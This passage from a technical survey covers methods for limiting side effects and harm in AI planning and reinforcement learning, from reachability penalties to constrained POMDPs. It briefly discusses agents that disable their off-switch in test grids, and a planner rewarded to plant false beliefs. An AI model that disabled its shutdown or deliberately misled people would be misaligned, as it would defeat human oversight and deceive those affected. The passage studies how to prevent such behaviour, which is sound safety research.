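α₁ × (its ordinary reward) + γ × α₂ × E[*V*(*h*, *s*)].

Here *V*(*h*, *s*) is the human's expected future reward when the true state is *s* and the human has observed *h*. It depends on both *h* and *s* because the human chooses actions based on *h*, while *s* determines what happens next. The E is an average over the things the human might want, and the two α's weight the robot's reward and the human's reward.

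An experiment tested this in a simulated kitchen with utensils in one cupboard and dishes in another. The table shows how much reward the human loses because of the robot's actions under each of three training methods.

| Situation | Robot takes the human's limited view into account | Robot considers only its own task | Robot assumes the human sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| The human needs the dishes | 0 | 7 | 0 |
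| The human needs the utensils | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The human needs the dishes and looks in only one cupboard | 0 | Task fails | 0 |
| A sign warns the human of a wet floor | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| An open cupboard would reveal expired food | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A robot that considers only its own task puts everything in the nearest cupboard and knocks over the sign. A robot that assumes the human sees everything also knocks over the sign, because such a human wouldn't need it. Only the robot that allows for the human's limited view puts everything back, drives around the sign and closes the cupboard containing the expired food.

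The result in the first row depends on the weights, and Klassen and colleagues set the human's weight to 4.01. Putting everything back costs the robot 4. It saves the human 7 if they want the dishes and nothing if they want the utensils. The robot considers these equally likely, so the expected saving is 3.5. With equal weights, the robot would do better to leave everything in the nearest cupboard.

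They also wrote the human's possible policies by hand. In an earlier workshop version, *Epistemic Side Effects & Avoiding Them (Sometimes)*, Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith suggest that the robot could simulate the human under many possible reward functions and learn a policy for each. This assumes that the robot has equivalent actions and knows what the human can observe.

The method penalises a false belief only if it lowers the human's expected reward. A robot could therefore tell a patient a comforting lie without penalty. Penalising false beliefs regardless of their effect on reward requires a model that represents beliefs explicitly.

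A classical planner can represent side effects as extra fluents. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) gives the example of a robot that opens a door while a person watches. The modeller adds the person's new belief that the door was unlocked as an effect of the action.

Counting changed fluents can miss beliefs that an action makes false. Suppose a nurse in another room believes that the fire door is closed, and the robot opens it. The fluent nurse-believes-door-closed stays true, so it does not add to the count, although her belief is now false. The modeller needs a further fluent, nurse-mistaken-about-door, which an axiom can derive by comparing her belief with the door's actual state.

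Klassen, Muise and McIlraith automate this kind of comparison in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences* (2023). Their program turns beliefs into fluents and can add a soft goal for every agent and every fact, for example that the agent has a correct belief about the fact. They tested it on problems in which agents walk around and share secrets, sometimes by making false announcements. With eight agents and a goal involving two beliefs, the ordinary plan had 4 actions. When soft goals for everyone to have correct beliefs were added, the planner returned a plan with 19 actions that satisfied 63 of them, and no plan could satisfy more than 64 at once.

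Most of those extra actions tell agents things they didn't know, which goes well beyond avoiding side effects and could violate someone's privacy. To protect only what agents already know, a designer would limit the soft goals to beliefs that are correct at the start.

The same program can also produce plans that mislead, as Klassen and colleagues showed by rewarding it for false beliefs instead of correct ones. On a problem with eight agents and a goal involving eight beliefs, it found a 27-action plan that left agents with 52 of a possible 64 false beliefs. To prevent misconceptions, a designer can give the same soft goals negative weights.

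## Limiting side effects when outcomes are random or the model is incomplete

Comparing the end of a plan with its start works in classical planning because only the agent changes anything. In an MDP, other people and natural processes change the world too. If a nurse eats her lunch while the hospital robot delivers medicine, the missing lunch would be counted among the robot's side effects in a before-and-after comparison. A designer therefore has to choose a baseline state to compare the actual one with.

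Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, study this choice for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy by trial and error. At each step, the agent's total reward is

*r*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) − β × *d*(*sₜ₊₁*; *s′ₜ₊₁*),

where *r* is the reward for the task, *s′ₜ₊₁* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β is the weight of the penalty. This is more flexible than a hard constraint. Making an omelette can earn enough to justify breaking eggs, while saving a few steps doesn't earn enough to justify breaking a vase.

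### Three baselines for a vase on a conveyor belt

In one of their tests, a vase moves along a conveyor belt and will break if it reaches the end. The agent gets a reward for taking the vase off the belt. In another, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry diner, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square.

The simplest baseline is the starting state. It works for the vase, which was intact at the start and should stay intact. But under this baseline the diner's meal also counts as damage, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, because the agent prevents a change that would otherwise have happened.

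The inaction baseline is the state the world would now be in if the agent had never acted. The diner eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent leaves the dish alone. The vase breaks in that world, so after rescuing it, the agent incurs a penalty at every step for the difference between an intact vase and a broken one. The agent can end the penalty by collecting its reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Undoing the result it was supposed to achieve in this way is called offsetting.

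In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed a stepwise baseline, the state that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent is penalized once for taking the vase off the belt, in the step that earns the reward. After that, doing nothing leaves the vase where it is, so the agent has no remaining penalty to offset.

| Baseline | Vase on the belt | Sushi on the belt |
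|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Rescues the vase | Takes the diner's food (interference) |
| Inaction since the start | Rescues the vase, then puts it back (offsetting) | Leaves the food |
| Stepwise inaction | Rescues the vase | Leaves the food |

These results also depend on the measure of deviation. If the penalty covers only irreversible losses, taking the vase off the belt is not penalized, so the agent has no reason to put it back, even under the inaction baseline.

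The stepwise comparison can miss delayed harm. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, doing nothing would no longer save it. Both groups therefore simulate the future twice, once from the actual state and once from the baseline state, with the agent idle in both. The vase breaks only in the first simulation, so the agent is penalized for putting it on the belt.

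*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a case that these simulations don't fix. An agent has to open the front door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation predicts this, so the agent receives a penalty as soon as it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door behind it. Once the door is open, inaction leads to a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the penalty. The eager version of the fluent count has the same fault.

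For this reason, the 2020 paper recommends running the baseline from the start, although this brings back offsetting. The agent should undo effects that were only a step towards the goal, like the open door, but not the goal itself, like the rescued vase. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using the task reward to prevent the second kind of undoing. If the agent earns reward in every state where the vase is intact, instead of once for lifting it, it loses that reward by putting the vase back on the belt.

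Every inaction baseline has the further problem that doing nothing can be disastrous. If a car on a winding road stops steering, it crashes. An agent compared against that baseline would get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. Following the road would be a better default, but a designer would have to work out such a default for each task.

### Counting the states an agent can still reach

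The obvious measure of deviation, how hard it is to get back to the baseline state, gives every irreversible action the maximum penalty. An agent that has to break one vase therefore gets no extra penalty for breaking a hundred.

Relative reachability, the measure that Krakovna and colleagues introduced in 2018, looks at all states instead of one. The reachability of state *y* from state *x* is

*R*(*x*; *y*) = max E[γᵣ^*N*],

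where *N* is the number of steps from *x* to *y*, the maximum is over all policies, and γᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γᵣ is 1, this is the best achievable probability of ever getting to *y*. The penalty is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

*d*(*sₜ*; *s′ₜ*) = (1/|*S*|) Σ max(*R*(*s′ₜ*; *s*) − *R*(*sₜ*; *s*), 0),

where the sum runs over all |*S*| states *s*.

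Suppose a room contains two vases and nothing else that can change. It has four possible states: both vases intact, only the first intact, only the second intact, and both broken. The agent can reach all four at the start. After it breaks the first vase, it can reach only the last two. With γᵣ = 1, each of the two states it can no longer reach adds 1 to the sum, so the penalty is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = 0.5.

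If the agent breaks the second vase too, one state remains and the loss from the start is 0.75. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from two, but the second adds only half as much as the first. In a room with ten vases, the first adds 0.5 and the tenth about 0.001, so an agent that has already broken several would have little reason to spare the rest.

The measured loss also depends on how the modeller describes the world. If the model has a single vase that can stand on any of ten shelves or be broken, breaking it removes 10 of 11 states, a loss of 0.91. If the vase has only one possible place, the loss is 0.5. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving states different weights, which people could help set. This would correct the count, but someone would have to say which states matter.

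In a test where the agent had to push a box out of its way, the agent using relative reachability pushed it to the side, where it could still be moved, instead of into a corner. The simpler measure failed this test with every baseline. The experiments, from 2018, use tiny grids because the exact method compares every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues also chose β by trying eight values and keeping the one that scored best on a hidden measure that included safety, but designers who could score safety that way would have little need for a general penalty.

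### Preserving the ability to pursue other rewards

Turner and colleagues expect designers to get the reward wrong and correct it later. The correction won't help if the agent has already broken equipment it needs for the correct task. The agent should therefore stay able to pursue other objectives, since one of them may resemble the correct one.

Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions *Rᵢ*. Let *Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) be the total *Rᵢ* the agent could expect if it took action *a* in state *s* and then did its best to maximise *Rᵢ*. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

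Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Qᵢ*(*s*, *a*) − *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅)|,

and the agent maximises

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Scale(*s*).

Scale(*s*) is usually the sum of the *Qᵢ*(*s*, ∅), which makes the penalty independent of the units of the auxiliary rewards. A larger λ makes the agent more cautious. In the experiments, reaching the goal earned 1 and ended the episode, which reduced every *Qᵢ* to zero. The ratio was then 1 and the net reward was 1 − λ, so an agent with λ above 1 never finished its task. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful.

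Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent a side effect. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that the values of many different objectives rise and fall together. For instance, jamming a crate into a corner reduces what the agent can achieve under almost any reward that involves the crate.

The penalty includes gains as well as losses to deter the agent from disabling its off-switch. If an agent expects people to switch it off, disabling the switch improves its prospects under every auxiliary reward, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage this. Krakovna and colleagues point out that including gains also penalizes desirable changes. For example, a robot would incur a penalty for repairing a broken lift.

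The 2019 tests compared several versions on five small grids.

| Version | Keeps crate out of corner | Avoids bumping into person | Leaves off-switch alone | Leaves rescued vase off belt | Doesn't block moving pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Full method | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
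| Inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

A version that learned without a model of the environment also failed the off-switch test, because it compared acting with idling for only one step. The agent could still disable the switch after one idle step, so disabling it immediately seemed to gain very little. With the paper's discount factor of 0.996, the penalty in a simple example is 1, whereas a comparison with actual shutdown would make it 250.

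*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts λ while the agent is running, so a designer no longer has to guess it. It replaces the *Qᵢ* with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for keeping error rates within a chosen limit. This gives a guarantee, valid for a finite number of observations, on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. However, adjustments of this kind depend on feedback about which outcomes were undesirable.

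### Rewarding the agent for keeping future tasks possible

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues derives a similar incentive from the idea that people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. The agent receives an extra reward for the future tasks it could still complete:

*r*_aux(*s*) = β × *D*(*s*) × Σ *F*(*i*) × *Vᵢ*(*s*).

*F*(*i*) is the probability of future task *i*, and *Vᵢ*(*s*) = E[γ^*Nᵢ*(*s*)], where *Nᵢ*(*s*) is the number of steps the agent would need to complete task *i* from *s*. The factor *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − γ otherwise. The paper gives every state an equal chance of being the next goal.

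By itself, this reward causes interference. A diner who eats the sushi makes every future task that involves the sushi impossible, so the agent takes the food away. To prevent this, the full method imagines a second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, for the same length of time. If the real agent is in state *s* and the imagined one in *s′*, the value of a future task becomes

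*Vᵢ*(*s*, *s′*) = E[γ^max(*Nᵢ*(*s*), *Nᵢ*(*s′*))].

The slower of the two agents determines the reward. If the real agent could put flowers in the vase in three steps and the imagined one in five, the value is γ⁵. If the diner has eaten the sushi in the imagined world, any task involving the sushi is worth 0, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it.

By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, an interference incentive exists if some policy gets more of the extra reward than the baseline policy does when the current task gives no reward. They prove that their method creates no such incentive in a deterministic environment, where it gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability.

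Agents that used the exact method caused no interference and no side effects in any of the four environments where it could run. A simpler method, which rewarded the agent for being able to return to the starting state, failed whenever the task required an irreversible step, such as collecting a coin. On the largest grid, with three coins and three boxes, the exact method ran out of memory. An approximation using a small neural network still caused about one side effect per episode there, compared with three for an agent with no extra reward.

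The proof doesn't extend to random events. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone will walk into the robot's room and knock over a vase. The robot shouldn't stop that person, but it also shouldn't break the vase in the other 90% of cases. It would have to compare its effects with what would have happened this time without it, not with an average. In a simulator, a designer can replay the same random numbers without the robot, but nobody can do that in a real room.

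The baseline is even harder to choose with several agents, for the same reason that checking do-no-harm requires testing every subset of a plan's actions. If two cleaning robots both wet the same floor, it would still be wet if only one had stayed idle, so neither incurs a penalty unless the baseline keeps both idle.

### Asking which features may change

These penalties apply equally to changes that everybody minds and changes that nobody minds. They also protect what the agent can do, whereas goal-preserving plans protect what other people can do. An alternative is for the agent to ask someone whether they mind a change.

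*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a method that Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh proposed in 2018. The agent has a factored state and doesn't know whether people would object if it changed certain features. It first looks for a policy that leaves all of these features alone. If it finds none, it asks a person about a limited number of them and plans again.

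The agent chooses its questions by minimax regret, which means it picks the questions whose largest possible regret is smallest. In general, regret is the difference between the best the agent could have done with full knowledge and what it does with the answers it has.

Suppose the hospital robot has three routes to a ward. One is worth 10 but requires opening a fire door, another is worth 8 but requires moving a bed, and a third is worth 3 but leaves the floor wet. Staying put is worth 0. The robot can ask one question. If it asks about the door and hears "no", it stays put and may lose 8, because people might have let it move the bed. If it asks about the bed or the floor and hears "no", it may lose 10, so it asks about the door. With two questions, it would ask about the door and the bed, and could lose at most 3.

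In 2020, the same researchers extended the method so that the agent recognises when a side effect is unavoidable and stops. Saisubramanian and colleagues object that people often want the agent to finish its task anyway and do as little damage as it can.

### Learning a penalty and setting a slack

Saisubramanian and colleagues study side effects that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and that the agent's model leaves out. Their main example is a robot that dirties a rug while pushing a box across a room. The robot collects feedback on its actions, learns to predict each action's penalty, and then plans again with two separate objectives. The main task comes first, but the designer allows a slack δ, the largest loss on that task they will accept to reduce harm.

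In each state, the planner keeps only the actions whose value for the main task is within η = (1 − γ)δ of the best. It then chooses the remaining action with the least predicted harm. The two objectives can have different units, such as minutes and cleaning costs.

A designer can calculate the slack needed to avoid the harm altogether. The program solves the task once with every action and again without the harmful ones, then compares the results. If the direct route takes 20 minutes and the route around the rug takes 23, the slack is 3 minutes. If no route avoids the rug, the program returns infinity and a person has to choose the slack.

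The researchers tested several kinds of feedback in simulations of box-pushing and driving. In the driving task, a car that drives fast through puddles splashes water, sometimes onto pedestrians.

| Feedback | What the agent learns | Result or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact penalties for random actions | How bad each sampled action is | Much less harm after 500 samples, but people can rarely give exact penalties |
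| Strict approval | Whether an action does any harm | Much less harm after 500 samples, but can't tell mild from severe |
| Lenient approval | Whether an action does severe harm | Misses mild harm |
| Corrections | A better action whenever a person stops the agent | Needs few samples, but someone has to watch constantly |
| Demonstrations | Where the agent's policy differs from a person's | Doesn't always reduce harm, because the agent learns nothing about states the person never visited |

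Strict approval did worse when some harm was unavoidable, because the agent couldn't pick the milder harm. Giving the agent more slack tended to reduce harm and raised the cost of the main task only slightly.

### Harm that depends on history

A passenger might accept a car that splashes through one puddle but not one that keeps splashing through puddles for the whole trip. The harm comes from repetition, so a penalty for each action can't represent it. The modeller could add a counter to the state, as with repeated outages of the oxygen pump, but would have to know in advance what to count, and every added variable makes planning harder.

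In *Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (2023), Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues learn the memory from examples. People label complete trips as harmless, mildly harmful or severely harmful, and a program uses the labelled trips to learn a finite-state controller, a small machine with a fixed number of nodes. After each action, the controller moves to another node based on what just happened, such as "drove fast through a puddle near pedestrians". At the end, it predicts the trip's harm category. The planner then treats each combination of a controller node and an ordinary state as a single state.

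The planner maximises the main reward while obeying two kinds of limit:

- The expected loss on the main task must be at most the slack ζ.
- For each category of harm *c*, the sum Σ γᵗ Pr(*Eₜ* = *c*) must be at most a threshold α_*c*, where *Eₜ* is the category the controller reports at time *t*.

The discount weakens the second limit on long trips. With γ = 0.99, a harm reported after 100 steps counts for only about 37% of its undiscounted value, so a threshold of 0.1 would allow that harm on about 27% of such trips. A threshold of 0, which the researchers used in their main tests, avoids this problem.

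With 75 labelled examples, an eight-node controller classified 91% of new box-pushing runs correctly. The driving task took 300 examples, and a seven-node controller reached 89%. Without an attempt to avoid harm, 95% of simulated box-pushing runs and all driving runs ended in severe harm. With the controller and a slack of 15%, no mild or severe harm occurred in 10,000 simulated driving runs. Box-pushing needed a slack of 20% because no acceptable policy existed at 15%.

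The earlier slack method failed in most of these tests, even when the harm depended on a single action and was modeled perfectly, because it limits how much slack the agent can use in each state. In one test, the robot could protect the rug by wrapping the box, which cost 5, equal to the total slack. With a discount factor of 0.99, the method allows only (1 − 0.99) × 5 = 0.05 in each state, so it ruled out wrapping. Srivastava and colleagues let the agent use all the slack in one state. The 2022 experiments used a discount factor of 0.95, which makes the allowance per state five times larger, though this may not fully explain why the earlier method did better there.

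### When the model omits the harmful feature

A general penalty spares the designer from listing harms, but it can't protect a feature that the state doesn't record.

| Method | What it needs | If the state has no record of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Reachability between states and a model of inaction | Breaking the vase changes no state, so the penalty is zero |
| Attainable utility preservation | Auxiliary rewards and a do-nothing action | No auxiliary reward can depend on the vase |
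| Future-task reward | Possible future tasks and a baseline policy | No future task can involve the vase |
| Minimax-regret queries | A list of features and someone to ask | The agent can't ask about the feature |
| Learned penalty with slack | A reliable model of the main task, and feedback | The agent learns a misleading average |
| Finite-state controller | Labelled runs and a way to describe each step | The controller can supply missing history but not missing facts |

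A misleading average penalty can be worse than no penalty. Saisubramanian and colleagues removed the floor type from the box-pushing model and found that feedback no longer worked well, because pushing the box was sometimes harmful and sometimes harmless for no reason the agent could detect. If a quarter of the sampled pushes were on the rug, at a penalty of 10 each, the agent would expect a penalty of 2.5 for every push, wherever it was. It would then expect a total penalty of 50 for the 20 pushes straight across the rug and 57.5 for the 23 pushes of the harmless detour, so the feedback would strengthen its preference for the shorter route across the rug.

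The person can change the room instead, which Saisubramanian and colleagues call environment shaping. The robot shows a few sample runs, and the person looks for a modification, such as removing the rug, that reduces the harm enough to justify the change. The robot's model doesn't need to include rugs. Changing the room can also prevent harm that no policy could avoid, as when a rug covers the entire floor, provided the robot can still do its task within its slack.

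Designers also simplify models deliberately to save planning time. *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models* (Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2019) describes a robot travelling on a pavement. The robot has a 10% chance of sliding into the street at high speed and a 2% chance at low speed. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action ignores the slide, so the robot may have to stop in the street and replan. The paper's method uses the full model wherever the estimated chance of reaching a dangerous state is at least 25%, and the simplified one elsewhere. In tests, this greatly reduced replanning in dangerous places without slowing the planner, but someone first had to specify which features make a state dangerous.

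## Setting limits on harm when the agent cannot see the whole state

Most methods for limiting side effects assume that the agent knows which state it is in. The hospital robot at the fire door doesn't know whether someone is behind the door, and initially believes there is a 0.1 probability that someone is. Its sensor is right 90% of the time. A "clear" reading, which occurs 82% of the time, lowers the probability to about 0.012, and a "person" reading, which occurs 18% of the time, raises it to 0.5. The designers have to decide how much risk of striking a person the robot may take and how to write that limit into the model.

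### Four ways to write the limit

In this constructed example, the robot receives a reward of 10 for delivering the medicine and nothing for staying out, and it can use the sensor once without penalty. If it goes straight in, it strikes someone with probability 0.1. If it uses the sensor first and enters only on a "clear" reading, the probability falls to 0.01, the chance that a person is there and the sensor misses them.

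Let *R* be the total reward and *H* the number of people the robot strikes.

| Rule | Formula | Best policy if delivery earns 10 | Best policy if delivery earns 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward, λ = 100 | Maximise E[*R*] − λ E[*H*] | Look, enter only on "clear" | Enter whatever the sensor reports |
| Limit on expected harm, *c* = 0.05 | Maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*H*] ≤ *c* | Look, enter on "clear" and 4 times in 9 on "person" | The same |
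| Limit on the probability of harm, δ = 0.05 | Maximise E[*R*] subject to Pr(*H* ≥ 1) ≤ δ | Look, enter on "clear" and 4 times in 9 on "person" | The same |
| Ban on any possible harm | Maximise E[*R*] subject to Pr(*H* ≥ 1) = 0 | Stay out | Stay out |

Under a penalty, the robot will violate the constraint if the reward is large enough. With a belief *b* that someone is there, entering is worthwhile whenever the reward for delivery exceeds λ*b*. After a "person" reading, any reward above 50 is enough. A designer might raise the reward for urgent blood from 10 to 60 only to speed up delivery, but the robot would then enter whatever its sensor reads.

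A limit on expected harm caps the robot's total risk however large the reward, but the reward still determines where the robot takes that risk. If two doors share one limit, the robot will take more risk at the door where each unit of risk brings more reward.

The limits on expected harm and on the probability of harm give the same result here because the robot can strike at most one person. They can give different results when one accident can hurt several people. A route with a 1% chance of a crash that injures ten people has a probability of harm of 0.01 but an expected harm of 0.1, so it passes the third rule and fails the second. If both rules use the same number as the limit, any route that passes the second also passes the third, because the expected number of injuries is never smaller than the probability of at least one.

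A limit on the probability of harm also doesn't restrict further injuries after the first, because the probability of harm in that course of events is already 1. To handle such a limit with methods for expected harm, a modeller can add a permanent fact that records the first injury and count one unit of harm when that fact becomes true, provided the model doesn't discount later harm.

The ban keeps the robot out permanently, because no number of "clear" readings from an imperfect sensor brings the belief down to zero. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) calls worst-case limits overly conservative for this reason. A ban works better for harms the agent can rule out by its own choice, such as unplugging an oxygen pump.

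### Keeping the ethics apart from the task

In 2021, Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, argued against putting ethics into the reward. A small change to a reward function can change an agent's behaviour a great deal, and a single number forces the designer to convert things that have no common scale. They separate the problem into three parts:

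- The *decision model* describes the task and nothing else. In their paper, it is an MDP.
- The *ethical context* holds the information needed for moral judgement, such as a list of forbidden states.
- The *moral principle* ρ takes a whole policy and returns "moral" or "immoral".

The agent then looks for the policy π that maximises the task value, *V*^π, subject to ρ(π). If no policy satisfies this constraint, the system is called unrealizable, and its developer has to reconsider the model or the ethical context.

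A standard linear program can find the best policy if the moral principle can be written as linear constraints on the program's variables. Each variable μ(*s*, *a*) is the discounted number of times the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, and the value of the task is a weighted sum of these variables. Svegliato and colleagues write each of three moral principles in this form.

**Divine command theory** holds that an act is wrong if a divine authority forbids it. Given a set *F* of forbidden states, a policy is moral exactly when

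*T*(*s*, π(*s*), *f*) = 0 for every state *s* and every *f* in *F*.

This rule bans any possible harm. As printed, it covers even states the agent never visits, so one such state where harm can't be ruled out could make the whole task unrealizable. The linear program checks only states the policy reaches, which seems the better rule.

**Prima facie duties**, a theory from the philosopher W. D. Ross, holds that people have several basic duties that can conflict. Neglecting duty δ in state *s* carries a penalty φ(δ, *s*). The expected penalty from state *s* onwards is

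*J*(*s*) = Σ *T*(*s*, π(*s*), *s′*) [Σ φ(δ, *s′*) + *J*(*s′*)],

where the outer sum covers the next states *s′* and the inner one the duties neglected there. A policy is moral if the average of *J* over the possible starting states is at most a tolerance τ. This is a limit on expected harm.

**Virtue ethics** judges an act by whether a virtuous person would do it. The ethical context contains examples of such a person's behaviour, and a policy is moral if, in every state, it chooses an action that appears with that state in some example. An agent in a state that no example covers therefore has no moral action. The printed linear constraint also caps each permitted μ(*s*, *a*) at 1. A car parked at its destination would exceed that cap because μ counts repeated steps, so the cap should be at least 1/(1 − γ).

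Svegliato and colleagues describe these encodings as simplified. The formulas contain less than their philosophical names imply. For example, the encoding of divine command theory is a list of forbidden states, which anyone could write without appealing to a god.

### What the limits cost a self-driving car

Svegliato and colleagues tested the framework on a simulated car that crosses a city as quickly as it can. Pedestrian traffic on each road is light with probability 0.8 and heavy with probability 0.2, and the car can drive 10 miles per hour below the speed limit, at the limit, or 10 above it. The table shows what they call the price of morality, which is the value the car loses on three trips compared with a car that has no ethical limits.

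| Principle | Setting | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden states | No speeding | 14.55% | 15.33% | 20.12% |
| Forbidden states | Also no driving at the limit in heavy traffic | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Duties | Tolerance 3 | 16.07% | 16.52% | 24.30% |
| Duties | Tolerance 9 | 7.91% | 7.15% | 18.87% |
| Examples | Cautious drivers | 21.13% | 22.35% | 27.92% |
| Examples | Also avoiding highways and crowded places | 40.89% | 94.43% | 30.28% |

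The second and fifth rows are identical because the longer list of forbidden states lets the car drive at the limit in light traffic and below it in heavy traffic, as the cautious drivers do. The two rival moral theories led to the same result once their details were specified.

The last row doesn't fit the printed definition. If a policy only has to match at least one example, adding examples can never rule out a policy, so the price could not rise. The program probably required the car both to be cautious and to avoid the listed places.

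With a tolerance of 9, the car mostly drove at the speeds the longer list of forbidden states would require, but it used up its tolerance on the first road, where it sometimes sped in light traffic and drove at the limit in heavy traffic. The total met the constraint, but the people on that road bore the whole risk. A designer who cares how risk is distributed among people needs something like the moral community that Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein add to the framework in *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities*.

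Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven planning and robotics experts to enforce a set of driving rules in two ways. With the duties framework, all seven produced optimal policies that met the rules, in 24 minutes on average. When they changed the reward function instead, they took 45 minutes, and most of the policies were either too slow or broke the rules too often. This supports separating ethics from the task, but the sample is tiny and the exercise favoured the framework. One rule allowed a certain kind of driving "at most once in expectation". A developer can enter that limit directly as a tolerance in the framework, but can only approximate it in a reward function by trial and error.

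### Principles that judge beliefs

The simulated car can see how heavy the traffic is. Nashed's *Selected Publications* lists the extension to hidden states, *Ethically Compliant Autonomous Systems under Partial Observability*, which Qingyuan Lu, Svegliato, Nashed, Zilberstein and Stuart Russell presented at a robotics conference in 2024. The translations below are built directly from the 2021 definitions, not taken from the 2024 paper. They show what has to change when a policy gives an action for each belief.

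For forbidden states, the direct translation is

Σ *b*(*s*) *T*(*s*, π(*b*), *f*) = 0 for every belief *b* the agent can reach and every *f* in *F*.

If a principle sets the allowed probability of harm to 0, an action has to be safe in every state that the agent can't rule out. A robot that can't rule out harm from opening a door will therefore never open it. A designer can replace the 0 with a small number, but the principle then permits some risk of the harm it forbids, and someone has to justify the number.

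The duties principle needs almost no change. It already averages over outcomes, so it can also average over hidden states, starting from the initial belief.

The examples are a bigger problem, because the nurse can see whether somebody is behind the door. She waits if somebody is there and walks through if not. The robot gives some probability to both situations, and no single action matches what she does in both. She also never uses the robot's sensor, so no example permits the robot to use it. The examples would have to come from people with the same limited view as the robot, and the robot would have to treat similar beliefs as equivalent, because it will rarely have exactly the same belief as the person it is imitating.

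Nallur describes a related difficulty with learned behaviour, where the designer has to make sure that the agent can work out the right action from what it observes. If the robot's sensor detected only movement, it would miss someone standing still, and no principle about beliefs would protect that person.

Compliance also changes meaning. If the robot enters after a "clear" reading and strikes someone, it has still kept to a limit of 0.05 on believed risk, because its belief that someone was there was 0.012. That seems fair to the robot's designers only if the probabilities were right. If people actually stand behind the door 30% of the time, rather than the assumed 10%, entering only on "clear" strikes someone with probability 0.03. This is three times the calculated figure, and the robot's calculations don't reveal the error.

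The price of morality also needs a new definition. Svegliato and colleagues define it as the largest loss of value over all states. The largest loss over all beliefs would nearly always be the entire value of the task, since in some belief the robot has to give up. After a "person" reading, for example, it loses all 10. The loss at the initial belief is more informative. A robot that enters only on "clear" has an expected value of 8.2, compared with 10 for one that always enters, so the loss is 1.8. With a perfect sensor, it would enter 90% of the time and have an expected value of 9. Of the 1.8, then, 1.0 comes from not striking people and 0.8 from sensor errors, which the designers could reduce by buying a better sensor.

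### An overall limit can permit a reckless step

Researchers call a POMDP with a limit on expected cost a constrained POMDP, or C-POMDP. Its policy must maximise the expected reward *V_R*(*b*₀) subject to

*V_C*(*b*₀) ≤ *ĉ*,

where *V_C* is the expected discounted sum of costs, *ĉ* is the limit and *b*₀ is the initial belief. There can be several costs, each with its own limit. A probability limit that the modeller has rewritten with a permanent fact has the same form.

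The limit applies only to the initial belief, which explains the odd policy in the second and third rows of the first table. With *ĉ* = 0.05, entering on "clear" uses 0.01 of the limit and leaves 0.04. Entering after every "person" reading would add 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09, so the robot can enter after 0.04/0.09 of those readings, or 4 in 9. The best policy does this because it raises deliveries from 82% to 90% of trips. Each time the robot enters after a "person" reading, its belief gives a 50% chance that it will strike someone.

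The risk to someone who is behind the door is much higher than the overall figure. The sensor misses them 10% of the time, and the robot then enters. It also enters after 4 in 9 of the readings that detect them, so it strikes them with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 4/9 = 0.5. If the robot entered only on "clear", that probability would be 0.1.

Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction", after a case in which the agent damages itself. A rover must cross a cave through tunnel A or tunnel B. Tunnel A offers more reward but is rocky with probability 0.5, and rocks damage the wheels at a cost of 10. Tunnel B is certainly free of rocks. The limit on expected cost is 5. The rover's observations are right 80% of the time, so its expected cost in tunnel A is 8 after seeing rocks and 2 after seeing none. In their simplified version, the best policy takes tunnel A in both cases,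 because the average expected cost is 5. In half of all runs, the rover therefore enters tunnel A with an expected cost above the limit, even though it could take tunnel B.

Forbidding random choices would fix the door example but not every case. With the limit at 0.05, the robot would have to enter after all "person" readings or none. But if the limit were 0.1, it could enter after every "person" reading without choosing randomly. The rover's policy doesn't involve random choices either.

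Replanning at each step doesn't help much. If the rover recalculates after seeing rocks and applies the limit of 5 afresh, it chooses tunnel B. That is safer, but the rover had headed for tunnel A expecting a reward it now won't collect. Ho and colleagues show that it would have earned more by committing to the other route at the start.

### Applying the limit at every later step

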